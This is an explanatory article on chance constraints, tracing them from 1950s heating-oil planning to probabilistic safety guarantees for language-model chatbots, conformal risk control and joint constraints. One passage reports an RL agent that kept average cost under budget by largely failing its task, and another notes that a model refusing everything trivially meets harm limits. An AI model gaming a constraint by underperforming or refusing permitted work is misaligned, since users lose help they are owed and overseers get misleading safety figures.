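# What a safety constraint held with probability at least p guarantees

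## What a chance constraint says and where it comes from

A chance constraint requires a system to stay within some limit with at least a stated probability, such as 95% or 99%. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, developed the idea in the 1950s while scheduling heating oil production. Planners of power grids, reservoirs, supply chains and communication networks have used it since, and AI researchers now write such constraints for language models. In all of these settings, the designer cannot control something that matters, such as the weather or the wording of the next question. A plan that handled every conceivable case would be very expensive or impossible.

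### An example in symbols

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A second program scores each answer for harmfulness between 0 and 1, and the company wants scores to stay at or below 0.4. It doubts that it can manage this for every answer, so it commits to 99 in 100. The standard way to write the commitment is

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ p

Here x is the decision, meaning everything the company chooses, such as the model's weights, its instructions and how readily it refuses. ξ (xi) is what the company does not choose and cannot know beforehand, which here is the question a user types and the random draws used to pick the model's words. The function g measures how far an answer lies past the limit. For the chatbot, g is the harm score minus 0.4, so an answer scoring 0.7 gives g = 0.3, a violation, and an answer scoring 0.1 gives g = −0.3, which is within the limit.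 P is a probability over some distribution of cases, called the reference distribution, and p is 0.99.

Much of the literature works with the violation probability, ε = 1 − p, which is the largest probability the company will accept of breaking the limit, here 0.01. Küçükyavuz and Jiang's (2021) survey of the field, *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, gives values of 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision makers. Chance constraints usually appear in optimisation problems. In one of the survey's examples, an electric utility minimises the expected cost of generation while keeping the probability that capacity falls short of peak demand below an acceptable level.

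The chatbot breaks the constraint when more than 1% of the answers it would give, across the whole reference distribution, score above 0.4, so a single harmful answer does not by itself break it. For any fixed x, the share of answers scoring above 0.4 is a definite number, even if nobody knows it. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, observe that the optimisation problem is likewise deterministic, although it concerns random events. It is a search among decisions whose violation rate is at most ε.

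### The same constraint as a quantile

Suppose the company collects 1,000 answers and sorts them by harm score, from lowest to highest. At least 99% of them are within the limit exactly when the 990th score is at most 0.4. The company can therefore check this by looking at the 990th score instead of counting violations.

In general, the chance constraint P(g ≤ 0) ≥ p is equivalent to q ≤ 0, where q is the p-quantile of g, the smallest number that g is at or below with probability at least p. People in finance call q the value at risk. If q ≤ 0, then g is at or below zero whenever it is at or below q, which happens with probability at least p, so the chance constraint holds. Conversely, if the chance constraint holds, then zero is one of the numbers that g is at or below with probability at least p. Since q is the smallest such number, q ≤ 0.

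The quantile reading also shows more clearly than the probability notation that the scores of the ten answers beyond the 990th don't affect compliance. The company would be equally compliant if they all scored 0.41 or all scored 1.0. For this reason, some designers prefer the conditional value at risk, which is an average over the worst cases.

### How much margin a given p costs

With a known distribution the quantile becomes a number, and the constraint becomes an ordinary one with a safety margin built in. Take a supplier who must choose a stock of heating oil x before knowing the winter's demand ξ. The limit is that demand must not exceed stock, so g = ξ − x, and the chance constraint reduces to x being at least the p-quantile of demand. If demand follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition is

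x ≥ μ + z·σ

where z is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution: 1.64 for p = 0.95 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With mean demand of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000, the supplier needs these stocks:

| p | ε | Margin in standard deviations | Stock (barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 116,400 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 123,300 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 130,900 |

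A supplier who plans for average demand runs short in half of all winters. Raising the probability of meeting demand from 95% to 99% takes about 6,900 extra barrels and makes shortages one-fifth as frequent, which is a good trade if demand is normally distributed.

The margin can also depend on the decision. *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables* (Hillier, 1966) gives an example that can be read as a budgeting problem. There are five possible projects, each with an average cost of 10 and a variance of 10. The budget is also uncertain, with an average of 50 and a variance of 50. On averages alone, all five projects fit. But suppose the constraint requires a margin of two standard deviations, which for normal distributions means p is about 0.977. Each added project increases the margin because its cost is uncertain. With the margin included, three projects come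 to 47.9 and four come to 59.0, so only three fit.

Geng and Xie suggest that the Gaussian case may be the only kind of chance constraint that is easy to solve, and then only for a single limit with ε no larger than one half. In general, even computing the probability that one candidate decision stays within the limits can be intractable, and the acceptable decisions need not form a convex set, which efficient optimisation methods rely on. The classical method assumes normal distributions whose means and covariances the planner already knows. Díaz-García and Caro-Lopera (2025) call the normality assumption very restrictive in *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach*.

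The chatbot example supports their point. Its harm scores probably cluster near zero with a few high ones, unlike a bell curve, so 2.33 standard deviations below 0.4 would be the wrong target for its average. When the shape of the distribution was unknown, Hillier fell back on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any shape. It raises the margin to about 4.4 standard deviations at 95% and 9.9 at 99%. Hillier warned that this would usually be far more than necessary, because the bound must hold even for the worst possible distribution.

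### Heating oil

Chance constraints started with the oil supplier's problem. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) modelled the scheduling of heating oil production at several refineries, where weather and demand were uncertain, storage was limited and minimum supplies had to be maintained. Symonds worked at the Esso Standard Oil Company. In a later paper with two other colleagues, two of the three described how they arrived at the idea. Their first attempt was a worst-case model.

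Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team first treated the problem as a game against nature, choosing the plan that would do best against the most damaging weather. They disliked this approach because it attributed "clairvoyant malevolence" to the weather. In addition, the company's stated policy was to supply all demand, but some winters could produce more demand than its resources could meet. The team found that this had already happened several times, and that extraordinary measures outside the company's control had relieved the crises. They therefore looked for a way to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", and the chance constraint was the result.

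A year later, Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced the name and the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. They presented the method as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty, using an industrial example. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) then studied when such a problem reduces to one with no random elements, as in the oil stock example above.

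### Always, on average, or at a price

Three other requirements compete with the chance constraint, and people slide between them easily.

The strictest option is to respect the limit always. This requires no choice of p, and for some limits it is both achievable and right. Often, though, it is impossible. If demand is normally distributed, no finite stock covers every winter, because the required margin grows without bound as p approaches 1. Küçükyavuz and Jiang make the milder and more common objection that requiring the limit to hold in every possible outcome can make a plan overly conservative. Some AI work still aims for this standard. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses "almost surely" in its title, the mathematical term for "with probability one".

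A second option, and the usual one in AI training, is to keep the average harm low. Safe RLHF, for example, trains a language model on separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, and requires the expected harm score to stay below a threshold (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). But serious violations can be common even when the average is low. Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example in which an agent runs 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. Ninety episodes have no cost, and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The average is 10, well within budget, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. A chance constraint with p = 0.95 on the same budget would reject this agent.

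Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) proved in *Beyond Average Safety* that, for any average budget μ and any higher threshold τ, average harm can stay within the budget while harm exceeds τ in a share α of cases, as long as α times τ is below μ. The proof sets harm slightly above τ in that share of cases and at zero in the rest. With a budget of 25 and a threshold of 100, harm can exceed the threshold in any share of cases below a quarter. The budget does limit that share, since harm that is never negative and averages at most 25 cannot reach 100 in more than a quarter of cases. But lowering that limit to 1% by controlling the average alone would require cutting the budget from 25 to 1.

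Trained agents show this pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested constrained policy optimization, a standard method of limiting average cost, on a simulated task in which an agent must reach goals among hazards. Over three training runs, the cost averaged 19 per episode, under the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. The agent kept its average cost under budget by largely failing at the task. It earned a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other methods, all of which exceeded the budget on average.

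The remaining option is to subtract a penalty for harm from usefulness and let training find the best balance. This fixes the penalty per violation but doesn't limit how often violations occur. Suppose model A has a usefulness of 80 and violates the limit in 1% of cases, while model B has a usefulness of 85 and violates it in 5%. With a penalty of 100 per violation, A scores 79 and B scores 80, so B wins. With a penalty of 200, A wins by 78 to 75. A chance constraint with ε = 0.02 allows violations in at most 2% of cases, so it excludes B without anyone having to guess how to weigh harm against usefulness.

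Developers often use a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on the cost penalty during training until average cost is within its limit. This brings back the weakness of averages. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean cost incur the same penalty, however differently the cost is spread over episodes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the adjustment guarantees compliance only on average across training iterations.

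### What "with probability at least p" leaves open

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) limited the probability that training returns an unsafe language model, though it still defined "unsafe" by the model's expected harm. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, limited the rate of invalid answers to a given question. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limited the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model noticeably worse.

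All of these are probabilistic promises about language models, and the probability refers to something different each time: the outcome of a training procedure, the random wording of answers to one fixed question, and a collection of examples. Someone who reads only "safe with probability at least 99%" could not tell which of them applies. For the medicine chatbot, the company would still have to settle the following:

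- What exactly counts as a violation, and over which questions does the probability run? Ordinary customers and people trying to trick the chatbot will produce very different rates.
- If there are also limits on privacy and on legal advice, does the 99% apply to each limit or to all of them at once?
- Is the promise about one answer, one conversation or a year of service?
- How harmful may the remaining 1% be?
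- How well does the company know what users will ask, and does the promise survive a change in what they ask?
- How can training enforce a limit on a count of violations?
- How many test answers does the company need before it may state that the constraint holds?
- What happens to the user who receives one of the bad answers, and who steps in?
- Why 99%, given what a violation costs and what it would cost to prevent more of them?

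## Defining the violation and the cases the probability covers

Counting violations requires a rule that classes every answer as a violation or not. The medicine chatbot's rule counts any answer with a harm score above 0.4, and moving such a line can nearly triple the reported rate. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and had another language model grade the answers. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the grader labelled 83.1% of answers as refusals, 5.9% as full compliance and 10.9% as partial, meaning limited information with caveats or warnings. The model's violation rate is therefore about 6% if only full compliance counts and about 17% if partial answers do too. A company has to decide what counts before it tests anything, and probably separately for each kind of request, since a partial answer to a request for song lyrics matters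 less than one to a request for a poison. The grade is also only an approximate measure of harm, and graders make mistakes.

### Where the randomness comes from

A probability also needs a set of cases, and a language model's behaviour varies from one occasion to the next for several reasons.

One reason is that a model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the company sent one question 1,000 times and 10 of the answers were harmful, that question's violation rate would be about 1%, and "99% safe" would describe only that question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate the prompt's elicitation probability and reports that it is small but nonzero for many prompts, including some that the model nearly always refuses.

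A company usually means an average over prompts as well. The reference distribution then has to specify how often each kind of question comes up. Questions written by the company's staff would probably give a different rate from a log of last month's traffic.

The company could also count users. Suppose 1,000 users receive ten answers each, and 100 of the 10,000 answers are harmful. The rate per answer is 1%, but the share of users who received a harmful answer is 10% if the 100 answers went to different people and 1% if they all went to the same ten. OpenAI's figures on users in distress also differ by unit. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. These figures describe users' condition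 rather than model failures, but a failure rate would depend on the unit in the same way.

Finally, the unit can be a whole conversation or task, which fails if anything in it goes wrong. A rate measured on single exchanges doesn't carry over to whole conversations, partly because a long conversation has more chances to fail. Safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation grows, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but respond less safely many messages later.

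### Two models with the same violation rate

Suppose every prompt sent to model A has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, while model B is safe every time on 99% of prompts and harmful every time on the other 1%. A model's overall violation rate is the average of its violation rates on individual prompts, weighted by how often each prompt comes up. That average is 1% for both models, so both satisfy a chance constraint with p = 0.99.

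Anyone who asks one of B's bad questions will get a harmful answer every time, so the guarantee doesn't protect them. B's overall violation rate also depends entirely on how common those questions are. If they are the questions about children's doses, they might make up 1% of the test questions but 10% of real traffic after a parenting website starts linking to the chatbot. B's violation rate would then rise from 1% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed.

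| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on most prompts | 1% | 0% |
| Violation rate on the worst prompts | 1% | 100% |
| Overall rate, bad prompts 1% of traffic | 1% | 1% |
| Overall rate, bad prompts 10% of traffic | 1% | 10% |

The two models also need different fixes. Once the company has found B's bad questions, it can route them to a pharmacist, but no list of questions would help with A.

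The models in Larsen's experiment look more like B, though some prompts behave like A. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times per model, at four levels of randomness. Between 72% and 82% of prompts, depending on the model, got the same label every time. The rest changed label at least once, and for a few the label was close to random. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, nearly nine in ten copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the self-harm requests. Even with the randomness set to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely word, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the grader.

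A company that wants to rule out model B can write the constraint on two levels, for example by requiring that at most 0.1% of prompts have a violation rate above 5%. Jones and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 5%, that share is zero for model A and 1% for model B, so A passes and B fails. Checking this constraint requires estimating a rate for each prompt, which takes many answers per prompt instead of one.

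### What filtering and refusing do to the rate

Most deployed systems filter the model's answers before showing them to users. Filtering changes the violation rate and can even raise it. Suppose 2% of raw answers are harmful, and a filter discards half of the good answers but only a tenth of the harmful ones. This could happen if the filter removes hesitant answers and the harmful ones tend to be fluent. Out of 1,000 answers, 490 of the 980 good ones and 18 of the 20 harmful ones remain, so about 3.5% of the 508 answers users see are harmful.

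The filter did reduce the number of harmful answers, from 20 to 18. So the rate per question asked fell from 2% to 1.8%, while the rate per delivered answer rose to 3.5%. A written constraint has to say which of these it limits. Mohandas chose the rate among accepted answers, on the ground that these are the ones users see:

P(violation | accepted) = P(violation and accepted) / P(accepted)

This rate falls only if the filter discards a larger share of the harmful answers than of the good ones. A filter that discards 90% of harmful answers and 5% of good ones would lower the rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

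Even a perfect filter has to withhold a certain number of answers. If a share μ of raw answers are violations and the filter removes only violations, amounting to a share w of all answers, then (μ − w)/(1 − w) of the delivered answers are still violations. Bringing this down to ε requires

w ≥ (μ − ε)/(1 − ε)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing the minimum share of outputs that must be withheld to meet an error target, before trying to certify anything. In one example, a 72-billion-parameter model extracted names from text with an average error of 24%. Reducing that to 10% would require withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an average error of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%. Real filters must withhold more, because they also discard good answers.

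A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so it satisfies any chance constraint on harm. In an optimisation problem, the objective penalises such a model for being useless. A safety guarantee stated without an objective needs a second figure, such as how often the model refuses questions it should answer. Some developers publish both figures. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports 99.78% harmless responses to requests that violate the company's policies and a 0.23% refusal rate on benign requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

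The first of these figures also covers only attempts to get something forbidden, since the test included no other requests. If such attempts made up one in 100 requests in ordinary traffic, and all other requests got safe answers, about one answer in 45,000 would be harmful.

### Conformal risk control

A company with a filter still has to decide how strict to make it. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, sets the strictness from a sample of graded cases. Suppose the chatbot has a setting λ (lambda), and the higher it is, the more readily the chatbot declines to answer and refers the user to a pharmacist. The company then proceeds as follows:

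1. It collects n questions from the reference distribution, together with the chatbot's answers, and grades them. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case and each value of λ, it records a loss. The loss is 1 if the user would receive a harmful answer, and 0 if the answer is acceptable or the chatbot declines.
3. For each λ, it averages the losses over the n cases. Call this average R̂(λ).
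4. It picks the smallest λ that satisfies the inequality below, in which B is the largest possible loss, here 1.
5. If no λ satisfies it, the company uses the strictest setting, at which the chatbot declines everything.

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

When losses are 0 or 1, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of harmful answers that would get through. With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.01, the company can accept a setting that lets through at most nine. The 1 added to k is for the next question, which the method assumes will go wrong because its outcome is unknown. At the same ε, no setting passes with fewer than 99 cases, even one that lets no harmful answers through.

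The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next question is at most ε. It requires the calibration cases and the next question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Let λ′ be the smallest setting that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below ε. The next question is equally likely to be any of these cases, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most ε. The company can't compute λ′ because it hasn't seen the next question. But it chose its setting by assuming the worst about that question, so the setting is at least as strict as λ′, and a stricter setting never increases the loss. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model.

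With a yes-or-no loss, expected loss is a probability, so this is a chance constraint with p = 1 − ε. With a graded loss, it limits only average harm, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The probability covers the draw of the calibration sample as well as the next question and the model's answer, so an unlucky calibration sample can leave the company with a setting that is too lax. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of intestinal polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits will have exceeded 10%. Other methods guarantee with a stated confidence that the rate itself stays within the limit, but they require stricter settings.

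The proof also requires that loss never rise as the setting gets stricter. The rate of harmful answers per question asked meets this condition, because declining a question can only remove a harmful answer, but the rate per delivered answer may not, as the bad filter above showed. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard theorem doesn't directly apply to the error rate among accepted answers, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, without the condition, expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

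Recent work relaxes this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the method needs only stability, which means roughly that adding or removing one case barely changes the chosen setting. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from the strictest setting and loosen it until the limit first fails, which gives a guarantee with some slack that depends on stability. They tested this on a language model's answers to medical questions, splitting the answers into claims and dropping those with low confidence. The share of false claims among the rest stayed within every target they tried.

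Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, used the original method to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to a better one. The cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scores the four options of a multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If the top-scoring option leads by more than a threshold, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the larger GPT-4.1 chooses among the options that scored close to the top. Overman and Bayati set the threshold on 400 questions, tested it on another 284, and repeated this 30 times.

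| Policy | Accuracy | Questions passed on | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| ε = 0.25 | 62.1% | 28% | $0.19 |
| ε = 0.10 | 76.6% | 62% | $0.41 |
| ε = 0.05 | 80.6% | 79% | $0.52 |
| Large model alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

The guarantee held on average at every level. Overman and Bayati counted a loss only when the large model would have been right and the threshold had ruled out its answer, so ε limits the drop in accuracy relative to the large model, not the share of wrong answers. At ε = 0.10, 23.4% of answers were wrong, but accuracy dropped by less than ten points, from the large model's 83.3% to 76.6%.

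### Why a guarantee for every input is out of reach

Conformal risk control would accept model B as readily as model A because its guarantee applies to the average over questions. Prinster and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee the natural one for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. Ideally, a stronger method would keep the rate within 1% for each question.

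A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for a particular group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. But Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, had proved that a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution only by giving ranges of infinite expected length. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, data on other people can't rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at this patient's exact combination of traits.

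For a chatbot, refusing every question is the equivalent of giving an infinitely wide range. The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur with positive probability, and a company can test a common question by sending it to the model many times, as Mohandas's method does. But most long prompts appear only once, and for those the company has to extrapolate from other prompts.

A weaker requirement is that the violation rate be at most ε in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases. A crude way to meet it is to keep violations to at most a share ε·δ of all cases. Then even if they all fall in one group of size δ, that group's rate is at most ε. For the chatbot, keeping every possible tenth of its traffic within 1% would take an overall rate of 0.1%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction ranges, no method that works for all distributions does essentially better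 than this. The requirement covers every possible group, including one made up of exactly the cases that go wrong.

### Guarantees for groups named in advance

The remedy that works is to name the groups beforehand, such as questions about children, pregnancy and drug interactions, and to calibrate a threshold for each. If every group's rate is at most 1%, so is the overall rate under any mix of the groups. The parenting website could then send as many parents as it liked, provided the questions within each group stayed similar. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys methods that instead add assumptions about the distribution.

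Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a system that lets a model decline science questions it is unsure of. The system aims to keep the error rate on answered questions at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. They calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded it in any of 500 trials.

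Salem and colleagues had sorted questions by the model's own confidence, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. This protection reduces the number of questions the model answers. In a test with no change in the mix, a version that certifies all the groups at once cut the share of questions Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 48%.

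Groups can also be defined by the correct label instead of the topic. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for language models that flag suspicious items such as emails, and limits false alarms among legitimate items. An average over all email would obscure the false-alarm rate whenever the mix of legitimate and malicious email changed. With a target of 1%, other ways of setting the threshold missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while the conformal threshold stayed within it.

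Each group needs its own graded cases, which limits how many groups there can be. In a test on a new set of questions, Salem and colleagues found that 25 graded examples were too few to certify any threshold at a 10% error limit. For the chatbot, conformal risk control at ε = 0.01 needs at least 99 cases per group, so 50 groups would take about 5,000 graded answers, and more if any of them were harmful.

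## Choosing between a promise for each limit and one for all limits together

Most systems have more than one limit. The medicine chatbot might have to avoid harmful advice, protect other customers' data and stay out of legal questions, and a developer's list of rules for a model can be much longer. The developer can require each limit to hold with at least some probability, or require all of them to hold together with at least some probability.

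Individual chance constraints give each limit its own probability. With m limits, g₁ to gₘ, they read

P(gᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − εᵢ, for each i from 1 to m

A joint chance constraint gives one probability that all the limits hold at once:

P(g₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

To check the individual form, the company counts the answers that break each rule separately. To check the joint form, it counts the answers that break at least one rule, so an answer that breaks five rules counts once. A joint constraint at 1% also keeps each rule within 1%, because every answer that breaks a given rule is included in the joint count. But keeping each rule within 1% doesn't keep the joint rate within 1%, and the joint rate can be much higher.

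### Twenty rules at 99% each

Suppose the chatbot has 20 rules and breaks each one in exactly 1% of answers. In 1,000 answers, it breaks each rule 10 times, for 200 violations in all. The number of answers that break at least one rule depends on how often violations occur in the same answer.

| How the violations fall | Answers per 1,000 that break a rule | Probability that all 20 rules hold |
|---|---|---|
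| Never two in the same answer | 200 | 0.80 |
| Independently of each other | 182 | 0.82 |
| Always in the same answers | 10 | 0.99 |

The top row is the worst case. It follows from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 20 × 0.01. The middle row is 0.99 to the 20th power, which is only slightly better than the worst case because rare, independent violations seldom occur in the same answer.

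Each rule's own violation rate is 1% in all three rows, so the company can't find out which row applies to its chatbot by testing the rules one at a time. The problem gets worse with more rules. With 100 rules, each followed 99% of the time, 63% of answers would break at least one rule if violations were independent, and the union bound would allow a chatbot that breaks a rule in every answer. The same arithmetic applies to a single limit that has to hold over many answers or many days.

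### Splitting the violation probability

The union bound also gives the simplest way to obtain a joint promise. The company chooses a total ε and divides it among the rules so that the shares ε₁ to εₘ add up to at most ε. If the probability of breaking each rule is at most its share, the probability of breaking at least one rule is at most ε. According to Geng and Xie, most people split ε equally. With a joint limit of 1% over 20 rules, an equal split allows each rule to fail in at most one answer in 2,000.

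If violations are independent, the equal split is barely stricter than necessary, since 20 rules at 0.05% each give a 0.995% chance of breaking at least one. If violations always coincide, that chance is only 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% the company was willing to accept.

The extra margin this requires depends on the distribution. Suppose an oil supplier has 20 depots, each facing normally distributed demand with a mean of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000. Lowering each depot's ε from 1% to 0.05% raises the margin from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations, so each depot needs 132,900 barrels instead of 123,300. If the supplier knows only the mean and the variance, it has to use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, and the same change in ε raises the margin from 9.9 to 44.7 standard deviations. Conformal risk control also needs more graded cases for calibration, at least 1,999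 at ε = 0.0005 compared with at least 99 at ε = 0.01.

An unequal split of ε can reduce the total margin. Suppose there are two depots, with standard deviations of 10,000 and 1,000 barrels, and a joint ε of 1%. Giving each depot 0.5% requires margins of 25,760 and 2,580 barrels. Giving the volatile depot 0.9% and the steady one 0.1% requires 23,660 and 3,090, which saves about 1,600 barrels for the same joint promise. The principle is to give most of ε to the limit that needs the largest margin. However, Geng and Xie report that the planning problem becomes intractable when the shares are also decisions, and that even the best split can leave the plan too cautious.

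Much of that excess caution comes from counting overlapping violations several times. Baker and Toomey (2016), in *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, proposed subtracting part of the overlap. They studied a local grid with many solar panels, where the voltage must stay below a maximum at every connection point. If Aᵢ is the event that limit i is broken, their bound is

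P(at least one Aᵢ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1) · P(all the Aᵢ together)

The sum counts a case that breaks all n limits n times instead of once, so the bound subtracts n − 1 times the probability of such a case. For the 20 rules that are always broken together, this gives 0.20 − 19 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is the exact probability of breaking at least one rule. But the bound corrects only for cases that break every limit. If 19 rules were always broken together and the twentieth was only ever broken alone, the correction would be zero.

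### Treating the largest excess as one limit

The joint constraint can also be written without any splitting. For each case, take the limit that is exceeded by the most, or that comes closest to being exceeded:

G(x, ξ) = max{g₁(x, ξ), …, gₘ(x, ξ)}

All the limits hold exactly when G ≤ 0, so the joint constraint is the same as P(G ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε. If an answer is 0.3 below the limit on harm, 0.1 below the limit on privacy and 0.05 above the limit on legal advice, then G = 0.05 and the answer counts as a violation. The quantile interpretation also applies, with the answers sorted by G instead of harm score.

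This rewriting is exact, while a split is not guaranteed to be. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, warn that the rewriting may destroy the simple structure of the separate limits. Even if each limit is a straight-line function of the uncertain quantity, their maximum has a kink wherever the largest one changes, so the formula that turned a single normally distributed limit into a fixed margin no longer applies. The scales of the limits also matter if G is used to measure how bad a case is, since an excess of 0.05 on harm and one of 0.05 on privacy may not be equally serious.

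*DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this form. The algorithm estimates the quantile of G from a sample, smooths the estimate so that an optimiser can follow its slope, and then adjusts the right-hand side until the plan stays within all its limits with the required probability.

### When the joint problem is convex

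Efficient optimisation methods rely on convex sets, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Joint constraints can easily break this property. Suppose demand surges at the northern depot in 1% of winters and at the southern depot in a different 1%, and the supplier may run short in at most 1% of winters. Preparing either depot for its surge is acceptable. A plan halfway between these two covers neither surge, so the supplier runs short in 2% of winters.

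Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, found an important class of problems without this trouble. If demand at each depot is independent, the probability that every depot has enough is a product, F₁(x₁) × … × Fₘ(xₘ), where Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that a stock of xᵢ covers demand at depot i. For many distributions that matter in practice, they showed, the constraint is not concave, which most optimisation methods of the time required. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

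ln F₁(x₁) + … + ln Fₘ(xₘ) ≥ ln p

Each term is concave for normal demand and several other common distributions, so the sum is concave and the acceptable stocks form a convex set. *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints* (1973) extended this result to a class of nonlinear models. But Miller and Wagner showed that the constraint is not concave, even for normal distributions, when the random quantities multiply the decisions, as an uncertain yield per acre multiplies the acres planted.

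Independence is a strong assumption, since a cold winter raises demand at every depot. The Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa removed it. Prékopa (1971), in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, considered random quantities that may depend on one another, provided that their joint density is log-concave. A function f is log-concave if, for any two points u and v and any λ between 0 and 1,

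f(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≥ f(u)^λ · f(v)^(1−λ)

Normal densities are log-concave, whatever the correlations, and so are uniform densities on convex regions. A log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, so this condition excludes the supplier with two separate surges.

Prékopa's theorem extends the inequality from densities to probabilities. Suppose plans a and b each satisfy the joint constraint. Let A be the set of demands that plan a can meet, and B the set that plan b can meet, so P(A) and P(B) are both at least p. If the limits are convex in the plan and the demand together, the plan halfway between a and b can meet any demand halfway between one in A and one in B. By the theorem, the set of these halfway demands has probability at least the square root of P(A) × P(B), which is at least p, so the halfway plan also satisfies the constraint. The same argument works for other blends, so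 the set of plans that satisfy the constraint is convex.

An optimiser needs the acceptable set to be convex and must also be able to compute the probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro call this combination a "rare commodity". In one of their examples, a single linear limit has coefficients distributed uniformly over a box. The acceptable set is convex for any ε below one half, but computing the probability accurately is intractable.

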